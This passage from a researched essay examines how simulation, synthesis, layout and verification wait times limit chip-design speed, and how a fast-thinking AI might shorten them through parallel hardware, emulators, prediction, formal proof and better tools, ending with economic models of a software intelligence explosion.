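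### A fault that a short test missed

Engineers can run short simulations instead of long ones, but a short run can mislead them, as happened with one of the Tokyo candidates. The agents had changed how the processor predicts which instructions will come next. In a test of ten CoreMark iterations, the changed version needed fewer cycles than the old one. Over the full 8,000 iterations on the board, it needed almost 10% more. After two board runs gave this result, the agent rejected the change. More than three hours later, a full-length simulation confirmed the board's cycle count.

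The agents then simulated the design again and recorded the time for each iteration. From iteration 2 to iteration 237, the changed version used 2.6% fewer cycles than the old one. At iteration 238 it abruptly slowed down, and it stayed slow through iteration 2,000, where this comparison ended, using 10.3% more cycles than the old version over that stretch.

The cause was a different predictor, which decides when the processor may read from memory. An out-of-order processor sometimes reads a value before an earlier instruction has written to the same place, and must then repeat the read. To prevent this, the predictor records which reads should wait. After one repeated read, it stored a setting that made the read wait for older writes to finish. A read that always waits never has to be repeated, so nothing triggered a correction. The read kept waiting even when it didn't need to, and it held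 up one of the queues for memory instructions. Clearing the setting instead of storing it removed the sudden slowdown in a run of 400 iterations, and the agents then chose a fix that needed no extra memory in the processor.

At the final design's speed, a simulation of ten iterations takes about 18 seconds, and one of 300 iterations, enough to expose this fault, takes about nine minutes. Engineers have to choose the length of a test before they know what it will find, and another fault might appear only at iteration 5,000. This is one reason they run so many long tests.

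The FPGA board let the agents choose between candidates sooner, but Itoh and Kadomoto still required a full-length simulation before accepting a final version, and its output had to match two separate runs on the board. This final check took about four hours.

### Synthesis, layout and timing analysis

Small designs go through synthesis and layout quickly. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed open-source tools on a 96-core computer, with designs for an old and relatively simple manufacturing process. A circuit of 751 cells took 2.9 minutes to go from RTL to a finished layout. PicoRV32, a small processor with 27,590 cells, took 18.3 minutes, and a design with 492,693 cells took 22.3. Positioning the cells and drawing the detailed wiring took 90% of PicoRV32's time.

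Layout for a commercial chip takes much longer, because the blocks are bigger and the requirements are stricter. Chinnery, who works on commercial layout tools at Siemens EDA, said in a 2026 conference talk, *Improving Runtime Scaling in the EDA Flow*, that these tools still need more than 24 hours per million gates to get from RTL to layout. The industrial designs in the talk had between 3.6 and 11.1 million cells, so a single run could take from several days to well over a week. *Loop Patterns Across the Stack*, a chapter of the Harvard textbook Architecture 2.0 (2026), uses a three-day run as its example of physical design. An AI with a k of 100 would experience those three days as ten months.

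Synthesis and layout have become only about ten times faster in 20 years, by Chinnery's estimate, while the best computers have become up to 100 times faster at work that they can divide among many cores. Most layout steps are hard to divide, because moving one cell changes the timing and the free space for others. Some steps use 40 threads, but the average over a whole run may be only ten.

The tools also contain more than 100 routines, each of which usually takes at most 5 to 10% of the time, so Amdahl's law applies within the software too. Suppose a graphics processor makes 90% of the initial placement routine ten times faster. That routine takes about a tenth of the stage before the clock network is built, and that stage takes about 30% of the whole run, so the run gets only 2 or 3% shorter. Synopsys' *Can GPUs Accelerate Digital Design Implementation?* reports that placing a block with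 1.4 million cells took 38 seconds with a graphics processor instead of 13 minutes. But if a full run on such a block takes more than a day, the 12 minutes saved are less than 1% of it.

Some of the waiting comes from inefficient code. Chinnery described a routine that rearranges the wiring used to test a chip after manufacture. On one design with 3.6 million cells, the original version got stuck, a first repair took 33 hours to run, and a rewritten version took 27 minutes. All the improvements to this code took one person about two and a half months. An AI that thought 100 times faster could do the thinking for such a rewrite in less than a day, so it could shorten some of its own waits by improving the tools. Most gains would be much smaller. On typical designs, the rewrite cut the routine's run time by only 25%, and the routine is a small part of the run.

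Timing analysis is easier to divide into parts. *STA Strategies for Fast and Efficient Signoff Performance for Multi-Billion Instance Designs* (Palaparthi, 2025) reports a run of about eight hours for a data-centre chip with roughly a billion cells. The software analysed the chip in sections, which was four times faster than analysing it whole. On another project, dividing the work among several computers cut each full analysis from a week to two days. This saved 30 days in total, which implies about six runs, presumably with repairs in between. Palaparthi was writing for Synopsys, which sells the software, so these are probably among its better results.

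The final check of the layout against the factory's rules can also take a day. Synopsys' *Taming Advanced Node Physical Verification* reports that Nvidia required a complete check of one very large graphics processor in 24 hours or less, and that Synopsys' software met this requirement.

### Simulating individual transistors

RTL simulation treats each signal as a string of zeros and ones and computes new values once per tick. Real signals are voltages that rise and fall gradually, and a circuit that works in RTL simulation may still fail because of its physical behaviour. For memory cells, radio circuits and other parts where the exact voltages matter, engineers use circuit-level simulators, often called SPICE after an early one. These simulators divide time into very short steps and, at each step, solve a large set of simultaneous equations for the voltages and currents in all the transistors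 and wires.

SPICE simulation is far slower than RTL simulation. *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* (2026) reports a test on a memory array with 262,144 transistors of an experimental type and over 1.5 million small electrical side effects of the wiring. Simulating 15 nanoseconds took about 15 minutes. At that rate, one second would take about 1,900 years. Engineers therefore simulate only short events, such as writing a value to memory.

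Even so, the runs can be very long. *Accelerating Transistor-Level Simulation of Integrated Circuits via Equivalence of RC Long-Chain Structures* (2025) describes a run with about a million wiring components that took 6.4 hours, and notes that industrial runs can take weeks or months. Gooch (2026), in *Accelerating Product Design from Silicon to Systems*, gives two examples from Synopsys. Adding graphics processors to ordinary ones cut the time for an analogue design from 40 days to five. For a design for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside AI chips, it cut the time from 29 days to 44 hours. At a k of 100, the 40 days would feel like 11 years, and the five days would feel like more than 16 months.

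### How much of the industry's time this takes

Siemens EDA's 2026 survey puts verification at about half of project time, but that figure is only a rough guide. *Effort Spent On Verification (Continued)* (2013), an earlier Siemens article by the survey's author, warns that the true effort is hard to measure, partly because design engineers also spend time on verification.

Engineers spend much of that half thinking. In the 2020 edition of the survey, verification engineers spent about 41% of their time debugging, according to Synopsys' *Boosting Chip Verification with Fast SoC Emulation*. If that proportion still holds, debugging takes about 20% of a project, and the other 30% goes to planning, writing and running tests and similar work. Only part of that 30% is spent waiting for computers, but debugging also involves some waiting, because engineers have to rerun simulations. The survey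 figures are therefore compatible with waiting taking up 30% of a project, but also with 10%.

Cadence (2026), which sells simulation software to Nvidia, says that thousands of Nvidia's engineers use billions of compute hours a year to run millions of tests. If a compute hour means one processor core working for one hour, two billion a year would keep about 230,000 cores busy day and night, or about 46 for each of 5,000 engineers. Each test would average hundreds or thousands of core-hours, so many "tests" are probably large batches of simulations that run at the same time.

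## Running simulations in parallel and on special hardware

More computers speed up testing only if they can share the work. Separate tests can easily run on separate machines, but a single long test is harder to split because each cycle depends on the one before. To spread such a test over many machines, engineers have to give each machine a part of the chip to simulate, and the machines must exchange signals during every simulated cycle.

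### Many short tests or one long one

The random tests that make up much of verification are independent, so they can run in parallel. Lin, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *From RTL to CUDA*, simulated an Nvidia design for an AI accelerator with 65,536 sets of test inputs at once. One graphics processor finished the batch 40 times faster than 80 threads on ordinary processors. Graphics processors are good at applying the same operation to many pieces of data, and every test needed the same operations. Emami, Bourgeat and Larus (2024) note in *Parendi* that with only about a thousand tests, the software from *From RTL to CUDA* was no faster than Verilator.

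How long a batch like this takes depends mostly on how much money there is to spend on cores. Tests that need 5,000 core-hours take 50 hours on 100 cores and half an hour on 10,000, as long as no single test takes more than half an hour.

Some tests last much longer. Starting an operating system on a simulated processor may take 700 million cycles, according to *CCSS* (2025), a proposal for special simulation hardware. At the 900 cycles per second that Verilator reached for the XiangShan processor, this would take nine days, or almost two and a half years for an AI with a k of 100. Running copies of the test on more computers would not produce the result any sooner.

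Benchmarks can be longer still. SPEC, a standard collection of programs for measuring processor speed, takes over 30 trillion instructions with its full inputs, according to *BOOMerang* (2026), a paper on an AI system that translates between RTL and simplified processor models. Verilator simulates the BOOM processor at about 9,000 cycles per second. At one instruction per cycle, the whole collection would take more than a century. Engineers can run the programs side by side, but a program with a twentieth of the instructions would still take about five years. *BOOMerang* uses FPGAs for these runs.

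### The dispute over serial speed

In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asked how much Intel's progress depended on the speed of its own computers. He imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that neither would make much difference, and that a new generation of chips might take 17 or 19 months instead of 18. He thought that Intel, if limited to the old hardware, would connect more machines into clusters.

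Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, disagreed in the comments on the essay. Engineers use physical simulations to find the slowest signal routes on a chip, and more accurate simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He thought progress was roughly proportional to computing power, and that design cycles in particular would shorten almost proportionally as computing power increased. He argued that clusters could not in general replace faster processors because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change. Few people could do this work, and Intel could not easily find more.

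Yudkowsky then pointed out that processors had already stopped getting much faster at doing one thing after another. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also needed less voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without making the chip much hotter. This ended when voltage could no longer fall in step with transistor size, a change that Emami and colleagues date to 2006. Chips have kept growing since then, and Emami and colleagues estimate that simulating a current chip as fast as engineers simulated the chips of 2006 would take hundreds or thousands of cores. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would now slow down if Intel needed ever faster single processors.

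Harris conceded that the need to write parallel software probably would not delay most improvements in chip design, at least for the next ten years. On fairly regular calculations, programmers had learned to get speedups almost proportional to the number of cores when using dozens of cores, and in many cases hundreds. He still expected delays for improvements that required a new way of simulating chips or a design that broke the assumptions built into existing programs.

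Another commenter objected that Moore's law should have either faltered when clock speeds stalled or sped up once money could buy parallel computing. For it to continue unchanged, parallel software would have had to improve at just the right rate, which seemed an unlikely coincidence. The same objection came up again in the 2012 debate.

In the 2012 debate, Cannell replied that it was no coincidence, because Moore's law was a business plan that the whole industry shared. Companies wrote parallel software only when they needed it to keep to the plan.

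Cannell explains the smooth curve but also accepts the critics' point that a company could buy more speed if it wanted to. The main obstacle Harris describes, a shortage of people who could write parallel programs, would matter much less to a company with fast AI programmers.

### Intel's own figures

Intel later published figures relevant to the dispute. *Moore's Law – Not Dead – and Intel's Use of HPC to Keep it Alive* (Stettler and Krishnapura, 2016) describes a simulation of a transistor so small that a single stray atom can disturb the current. The program has to account for every atom and solve the equations of quantum mechanics. Calculating the current at ten voltages would take one processor core nearly 15 years, but it took about a day on 20,000 cores.

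Fifteen years is about 5,480 days, so the cluster was roughly 5,500 times faster than one core. If the work had divided perfectly among the 20,000 cores, the cluster would have been 20,000 times faster and finished in 6.6 hours. Its efficiency was about 27%, but this is approximate because both times are rounded. Running the ten voltages in parallel probably gave a factor of ten, since each is largely a separate calculation. That leaves a speedup of about 550 from the 2,000 cores working on each voltage.

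Because of the lost efficiency, the job used three to four times as many core-hours, but Intel got the answer in a day. This is strong evidence that a company can shorten some very long waits by paying for more computing. But it applies most directly to process development, where each core has a lot of physics to compute before it needs results from the others. In RTL simulation, each core has much less to compute between exchanges of data.

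The growth of Intel's computing capacity for chip design also fits Cannell's account. It grew 46-fold between 2004 and the start of 2016, doubling about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. By then the company had about 130,000 servers for this work, with up to a million cores. The transistor count of the processors that Stettler and Krishnapura compare grew only ninefold in that time, from 150 million to 1.35 billion, so the computing needed per transistor seems to have risen.

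### Dividing one chip among thousands of cores

Emami and colleagues tried to divide a single RTL simulation as finely as possible. They used a machine with four Graphcore chips, which were designed for machine learning and have 1,472 small cores each. Their program, Parendi, assigns every core some of the simulated chip's registers. In each simulated cycle, the cores compute the new register values, wait until all of them have finished, send the new values to the cores that need them, and wait again. The simulation speed is therefore:

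cycles per second = 1 / (computing time + communication time + synchronisation time)

Adding cores shortens only the computing time and usually lengthens the other two. The simulation also can't run faster than its slowest core. If one register's new value takes two microseconds to compute, the simulation cannot exceed 500,000 cycles per second, however many cores it has.

The table compares Parendi with Verilator on an Intel server. All speeds are in simulated cycles per second.

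| Simulated design | Verilator, one thread | Verilator, best result with several threads | Parendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very small processor | 14,100,000 | 490,000 (2 threads) | 629,000 (111 cores) |
| About 20 small processors | 5,230 | 24,340 (26 threads) | 84,280 (1,472 cores) |
| About 220 small processors | 430 | 9,220 (28 threads) | 31,690 (5,888 cores) |

For the smallest design, adding a second thread made the simulation almost 29 times slower, because the threads spent nearly all their time waiting for each other. The largest design needs about 4.6 million instructions per simulated cycle. Dividing these among 28 threads gives each thread about 160,000 instructions between exchanges, enough to make the waiting tolerable, but dividing them among 5,888 cores gives each core fewer than 800. Parendi can still gain from so many cores because a Graphcore chip synchronises them in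 a few hundred of its own clock cycles, while an ordinary server can need several thousand to synchronise 56 threads.

Using four Graphcore chips instead of one made the simulation of one large design only 60% faster, because signals travel much more slowly between chips than within one. But a faster simulation can cost less. Emami and colleagues calculate that a billion cycles of a design with about 100 larger processors would take 7.3 hours on the Graphcore machine and 44 hours on an AMD server, and that renting the Graphcore machine for the job would cost about a quarter as much.

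Engineers can reduce the time cores spend waiting for each other by giving up some accuracy. In the talk *Multisim*, Madec (2025), an engineer at the AI chip company Axelera, complains that commercial simulators do not speed up well on big designs and proposes relaxing the rule that all parts stay on the same clock cycle. This makes sense for checking whether software gives the right answer, but is riskier for finding faults that depend on the exact order in which signals arrive.

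### Simulation on graphics processors

Graphics processors have thousands of cores, but groups of them have to carry out the same instruction at the same time. The parts of a simulated chip differ too much for this to work well. CCSS reports that simulating a single long test on a graphics processor can be up to ten times slower than running it with Verilator on an ordinary processor.

*GEM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that avoids much of this. It first translates the RTL into two elementary operations, AND and NOT, so that every part of the chip needs the same kind of work. It then divides the circuit into blocks and copies some of the logic that several blocks need, which is often faster than sending results between them. Each block keeps 8,192 signals in fast memory. The program combines these signals in pairs, handling 32 pairs with one instruction, then combines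 the results in pairs, and so on. This lets it compute 14 layers of logic before the blocks have to exchange anything.

The paper reports speedups of up to 64 times over the best simulators on ordinary processors. *Emulator-Like Simulation Acceleration on GPUs* (Murphy, 2025), a review with two other industry experts, reports that GEM on an Nvidia A100 was on average 20 times faster than a commercial simulator on one processor core for the smallest design tested, with 670,000 gates, but only 2.5 times faster for the largest, with 5.5 million. This trend is discouraging because leading chips have billions of gates. GEM also cannot yet divide a design among several graphics processors.

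GEM also lacks some features that verification engineers rely on. Commercial simulators can mark a signal as unknown, for instance when a register has no starting value, while GEM treats every signal as 0 or 1. GEM also recomputes parts of the chip whose inputs have not changed. Translating a design for GEM takes longer than compiling it for an ordinary simulator, although NVIDIA Research points out that engineers can then run many tests without translating it again. GEM is therefore more useful for a long test of a finished block than for a quick check after each edit.

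### Emulators and FPGAs

An emulator avoids most of the computing by turning the design into working circuits, usually on FPGAs. All parts of the simulated chip can then operate at once, as in the real chip. *Lotus* (Elsabbagh, Emer and Sanchez, 2026) explains that a design that fits on one FPGA can run at more than 100 million cycles per second. But a large chip needs tens to thousands of FPGAs, and a signal takes hundreds of nanoseconds to travel between them. If every simulated cycle must wait 300 nanoseconds for such a signal, the emulator cannot exceed 3.3 million cycles per second. In practice, emulators reach a few million at most, and each FPGA runs about 100 times slower than it could.

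At a million cycles per second, starting the operating system takes 12 minutes instead of nine days. Preparing the emulator for a large design takes days to weeks, because software has to divide the design among the FPGAs and then place and route each part. An AI with a k of 100 would experience the 12-minute run as 20 hours and a week of preparation as almost two years, so it would have a strong reason to collect many changes before preparing the emulator again.

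Some emulators, such as Cadence's Palladium, use custom processors instead of FPGAs, which makes them slower to run but quicker to prepare. NVIDIA used both Palladium and Cadence's FPGA-based Protium machines for its Blackwell chips. TechRadar's *Here's how Nvidia and AMD hardware are being used in surprising ways* reports a capacity of up to 48 billion gates for Palladium. Cadence (2025) says the machine can analyse the power use of a billion-gate AI chip over billions of cycles within a few hours, which suggests it runs at hundreds of thousands of cycles per second. Leading chip companies' design times already include the benefits of this hardware, so a fast AI could save time by using more of it, but not simply by introducing it.

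Two designs from 2026 are meant to make better use of each FPGA. Lotus fills eight FPGAs with 2,176 simple processor cores, which run small pieces of the simulation as soon as their inputs arrive. While some signals travel between FPGAs, the cores work on other pieces. In four tests, Lotus simulated between 485,000 and 2.5 million cycles per second. On average, it was eight times faster than a server with 128 cores and 42% faster than an emulator. The emulator speed is an estimate from published results for a research system, because commercial emulators were not available.

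Elsabbagh and colleagues wrote the programs for these four tests by hand. When they instead translated two designs from Verilog, a standard language for RTL code, Lotus ran at only 116,000 and 165,000 cycles per second, about a sixth of the estimated emulator speed. For the one circuit tested in both forms, the 128-core server simulated the handwritten version at 493,000 cycles per second and the translated version at 4,300. The translated version was more than a hundred times slower, even though it needed only 2.4 times as many instructions. The researchers blame the translation software and think that a lot of engineering could fix it. Since that engineering is thinking work, a fast AI might shorten its waits considerably without buying any hardware.

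The other design, *FoldSim* (Wang, Rout et al., 2026), fits a large chip onto a single FPGA. Chips contain many copies of the same circuit, so FoldSim builds the circuit once or a few times and lets the copies take turns using it. The FPGA stores the register values of each copy separately. For a small graphics processor, 1,467 units shared 35 physical circuits. Taking turns slows the simulation down, but no signal has to travel between FPGAs.

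This simulated graphics processor multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices in 4.24 seconds, about 22,000 times faster than the 26 hours the same multiplication took in software simulation. But building the FPGA version took 5.3 hours, so the first result arrived only about five times sooner. As in the Tokyo experiment, most of the benefit comes when engineers run many tests on the same version of a design. At a k of 100, the software run would feel to the AI like 108 days, the build like 22 days and each further run like seven minutes.

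Wang and colleagues also simulated a data centre with 1,024 small servers. One FPGA ran it at 16,300 cycles per second. An older system called FireSim had simulated a similar data centre on 256 FPGAs at 3.4 million cycles per second, so about 250 times the hardware gave roughly 210 times the speed. Splitting the simulation across FPGAs worked because servers exchange messages over a network, and a message takes two microseconds to cross one link. That is about 6,000 cycles of a three-gigahertz processor, so an FPGA can simulate thousands of cycles before it needs data from other FPGAs. The parts of a single processor, by contrast, often need each other's results within the same cycle.

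### Using the AI's own hardware

Several readers of Cannell's 2011 essay objected that anyone who could build hardware for such a fast mind could also build fast parallel computers for its simulations. Cannell's imagined brain could not run the simulations itself, because its circuits only imitated synapses. A chip with a model's weights permanently built in could not run them either. But today's AI models mostly run on graphics processors and similar chips, which can also run simulations.

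These chips are excellent for large batches of short tests, as Lin and colleagues showed, although memory limits the batch size. Emami and colleagues' largest design uses about 42 megabytes of data per simulated cycle, so a thousand tests at once would need at least 42 gigabytes. The gain is much smaller for one long test. On its largest design, GEM was 2.5 times as fast as simulation on a single processor core, and a server has dozens of cores. GEM also doesn't use the matrix-multiplying circuits that do most of an AI model's computation.

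Some other design tasks suit graphics processors better. Synopsys reports that its computational lithography software, which works out the patterns on the masks, had 30 times the throughput on graphics processors in 2025, up from five times in 2023. Cadence claims up to 80 times greater throughput for its own machine built from Nvidia chips. Both companies sell these products. Higher throughput also does not always mean a shorter wait for a single job.

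Moving hardware from thinking to simulation would add little thinking time at first. In the 24-month project with a waiting share of 30%, an AI with a k of 100 needs about five days for its thinking and then waits for 7.2 months. If its hardware had no other work, it would be idle 98% of the time. Suppose the company moved half the chips to simulation permanently, and that this doubled the thinking time and halved the waiting. The project would then need five more days of thinking but 3.6 fewer months of waiting. The company could instead rent the idle chips to other users, so the simulations would have to be worth more than the rental income.

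Adding hardware would help less as the long tests came to take up most of the remaining time. Suppose 4.8 of the 7.2 months go to work that can easily be split across machines, and the other 2.4 go to long tests and layout runs that cannot. With a hundred times the hardware, the divisible work would take a day and a half. If the long runs took as long as before, the project would last about 2.6 months, nine times faster than with human engineers. If special hardware also made the long runs five times faster, about the speedup FoldSim achieved with its build time included, the project would last three weeks, 34 times faster than with human engineers.

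Nobody has published how waiting time divides between batches of short tests and long runs. Surveys that Emami and colleagues cite report that hardware developers spend up to 24% of their time running simulations, but they do not separate the two or show how often either one delays a project.

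## Replacing simulation with prediction, proof and better judgement

Parallel machines and special hardware shorten simulation runs. A fast-thinking AI, with days or years of subjective time between results, could also look for ways to need fewer of them. It could predict results, prove that parts of the design are correct, try short tests first, reuse earlier work, choose designs that are easy to check, and write faster tools.

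### Predicting a result instead of computing it

A learned predictor is a program, usually a neural network, trained on the results of earlier simulations. It reads a description of a new design and estimates the simulator's output, such as the number of clock cycles a benchmark takes, without simulating those cycles. A predictor that took one second would be 14,000 times faster than the 3.91-hour CoreMark simulation in the Tokyo experiment.

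The gain is smaller when a learned model replaces only one part of a simulator. *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* replaces the usual transistor equations with a neural network, but its simulations are still slow because the simulator has to solve for the voltages in the whole memory array at every step.

An experiment in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows where a predictor would help. AI agents designed small circuits for an FPGA in up to five rounds. Each round allowed up to an hour for design work, then 75 minutes for simulation and 90 minutes for synthesis with place and route. For one matrix multiplication circuit, simulating the starting design took almost the full 75 minutes, and neither of the two AI models improved the design. Ding and colleagues think slow simulation may be the reason. They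 suggest that agents could use the design tool's speed estimates while they work and save full simulation for validation, but they haven't tested this.

A predictor is of little use when its errors are larger than the differences between designs. If it is typically wrong by 5%, it can't reliably rank two versions that differ by 3%. Choosing among many designs makes this worse, because the winner is often one whose speed was overestimated. If 1,000 designs are equally fast and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 5%, the design predicted to be fastest will seem about 16% faster than it is. Predictors also tend to be least reliable for designs unlike those in their training data, which are the ones a designer would most want to test.

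### Proof instead of test cases

A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, while a formal proof covers every pair at once.

Proof can also justify a change to a design. One of Ding and colleagues' circuits compares boxes in an image and discards a box if its overlap with another is more than half of the area the two cover together. If the boxes have areas a and b and overlap by i, they cover a + b − i, so the circuit checked whether a + b − i < 2i. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote this as a + b < 3i, which is equivalent but has one fewer subtraction. The shortest clock tick at which the circuit worked fell from 3.60 to 3.31 nanoseconds.

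One line of algebra shows that the two conditions agree for all boxes, but not that the new circuit is faster. Finding that out required running synthesis and place and route. The algebra also assumes that numbers can be any size, while a register has a fixed number of bits. If 3i didn't fit, the circuit could give a wrong answer, so a proper proof has to include the register width.

A proof covers only the properties someone has written down, and proofs get harder to complete as a design grows. A block with 300 one-bit registers has up to 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Proof programs don't check these one by one, but they often get stuck unless an engineer supplies intermediate facts to prove first. Finding those facts is mostly thinking, so a fast AI could probably use proof on much more of a chip than human teams do.

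### Short tests before long ones

On the final Tokyo design, simulating ten CoreMark iterations takes about 18 seconds, and simulating the full 8,000 takes 3.91 hours. An AI that made 20 changes in sequence and ran the full simulation after each one would wait 78 hours. If it ran the ten-iteration simulation after every change and the full one only twice, it would wait less than eight hours.

This works only if the short test ranks designs in the right order, and sometimes it doesn't. The Tokyo agents found a change that looked better over ten iterations but was almost 10% slower over 8,000. AI researchers have the same problem when they test ideas on small models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't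 look good at large scale".

Small tests can also underrate a design. The essay describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same performance in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs about 30 times larger. People may never look again at a design that a short test wrongly rejects, whereas wrongly favouring a design wastes only one long run.

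### Reusing earlier work

When only part of a design has changed, a tool can keep its earlier results for the rest. Almost all of the 24.5-minute FPGA evaluation in the Tokyo experiment was build time. If the tool had to rebuild only a tenth of the design, the wait could fall to about three minutes. The saving would often be smaller because, as Wang pointed out, a one-line change to a widely used signal can disrupt the layout over a large area.

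Small changes also tend to bring small gains. When Ding and colleagues had agents improve finished RTL, most of the successful rounds made local edits, which usually changed the number of clock cycles by less than 15%. Every larger improvement in speed came from a complete rewrite, which leaves a tool little to reuse.

### Designs that are easy to check

Engineers can also describe the design in a form that is quicker to test. In high-level synthesis, an engineer writes C++ code and a program translates it into RTL. The C++ code also runs as an ordinary program, so the engineer can check the calculation without simulating every clock cycle.

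Ding and colleagues found that agents working this way produced circuits 2.3 times as fast, on average, as agents writing RTL directly, or 2.6 times as fast when the agents then refined the generated RTL. These figures measure circuit speed, not design time, and each experiment ran only once. The translation program seems to have made up for some of the weaker AI model's lack of skill. On six tasks, that model's circuits were 40% as fast as the stronger one's when both wrote RTL, but 95% as fast when both wrote C++.

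The method can use a lot of silicon. For the box-comparing circuit, one agent's C++ version processed 256 boxes at once and took 127,000 clock cycles, compared with 1.86 million for the same agent's RTL version. But the C++ version used 118,000 of the FPGA's small logic units, compared with 5,454. Automatically written C++ can be wasteful too. In another task, a specialised compiler wrote the starting C++, which stored 405,000 numbers where 1,842 were enough. One agent noticed this, rewrote the C++ and cut the cycle count by 61%. Translation into RTL can also introduce errors or delays, so the experimenters still simulated the RTL.

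### Faster tools written by the AI

An AI could also rewrite the simulators and layout programs it waits for, as in Chinnery's example of a slow layout routine. AI systems have already improved their own computing in this way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that found better algorithms and cut the training time of language models by 1%.

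Improvements of this kind eventually run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program already running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. A new tool can also contain errors, and a faulty simulator could pass a chip design that doesn't work. To check for such errors, the AI would have to compare the new tool's results with the old one's on many designs, which means running the slow tool again.

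### A formula for substitution

Amdahl's law leaves out all these savings because it assumes that thinking never replaces a run. Economists use a more general formula for how well one input can replace another:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Here L is the amount of thinking, K the amount of computing and Y the pace of progress. All three equal 1 for a human team with today's computers. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking. The number r, which differs from the r used earlier for the reduction in waiting time, sets how easily thinking replaces computing. If r is 1, the two inputs are interchangeable, and if r is negative, progress needs both.

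Amdahl's law is the case r = −1. Keeping computing at K = 1, setting L to the thinking speedup k and setting 1 − a to the waiting share w gives:

Y = ((1 − w)/k + w)^(−1) = 1 / ((1 − w)/k + w)

For any negative r, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the computing term. Unlimited thinking therefore multiplies output by at most (1 − a)^(1/r). With a = 0.5, this limit is 2 when r = −1 and 32 when r = −0.2. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a), which has no upper limit as L grows.

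| r, with a = 0.5 | Speedup at k = 100 | at k = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Every speedup in the table implies a reduction in waiting. With a = 0.5, waiting takes up half of the human project. To finish the project in 1/32 of the time, the AI would have to cut the waiting at least 16-fold. At k = 100 and r = −0.2, it would have to cut the waiting to about a third, which seems quite possible with short tests and good predictions.

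The answer also depends heavily on a. If the waiting share is 30% (a = 0.7), an r of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 411. Reaching it would require cutting waiting more than 120-fold, which is hard to believe for a chip that needs thorough checks before tape-out.

### What AI researchers have estimated

Nearly all the recent argument about r concerns AI software research, where most experiments are training runs. The question in that research is whether AI systems could improve their own software faster and faster without more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

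*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, begins with the case that they would. Epoch AI took an r of about −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing. With a = 0.5, that would limit AI progress to about six times its current pace, however many brilliant researchers joined. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between roughly 2 and 100 times the current pace.

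Forethought gives several reasons why r should be closer to zero in AI research. The economic estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change it by many factors of ten. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers faster or smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also put r closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful, which fast AIs might do within days.

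The essay's range for r is −0.2 to 0. This rests partly on the author's view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given how much better researchers could choose, design and shorten their experiments. Because the author works back to r from this judgement about the ceiling, the range isn't independent evidence for a high ceiling. The author gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone will bring the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Another report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

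### Replies to the essay

One commenter on the essay's forum version, also called *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the formula is wrong for this purpose. It treats thinking and computing alike, so a low r also limits how much the same researchers can gain from more computing. Computing for AI experiments had grown roughly a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the human work had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If r were as low as −0.4, the share of companies' budgets spent on computing should have shrunk, but it clearly hadn't.

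Another commenter answered that computing had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so the ratio of computing to people should have changed anyway. The important question is how much the ratio changed in response to prices. The essay's author accepted the original objection to the simple formula, which made a low r seem even less likely. But the author thought the objection was weaker if K stands for the number of large experiments, meaning those that use perhaps 1% as much computing as training a leading model. The author guessed that this number had fallen a little over the past decade, because companies had scaled up their leading models faster than their computing for experiments.

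The commenter also imagined an AI company staffed by aliens who think ten times slower than people and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if extra speed helped all the way up to the human level and then stopped helping. The essay's author said this was probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling. One possible answer, the author added, is that human researchers already ask for more computing power, whereas the slow aliens might not have time to use what they had.

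The objection most relevant to chip design is that some experiments have to happen one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If each takes a minimum time, the number that can be run in a day limits progress even when computing is plentiful. The essay's author doubted that this would prevent large speedups in AI research but agreed that it would matter to some extent.

*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* criticizes the formula for covering only one period at a time and leaving out ideas from one period that make the same computers more productive in the next. The objection applies to chip design too. If an AI doubles the speed of its simulator, every later project benefits, and K in the formula effectively doubles.

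### Newer estimates

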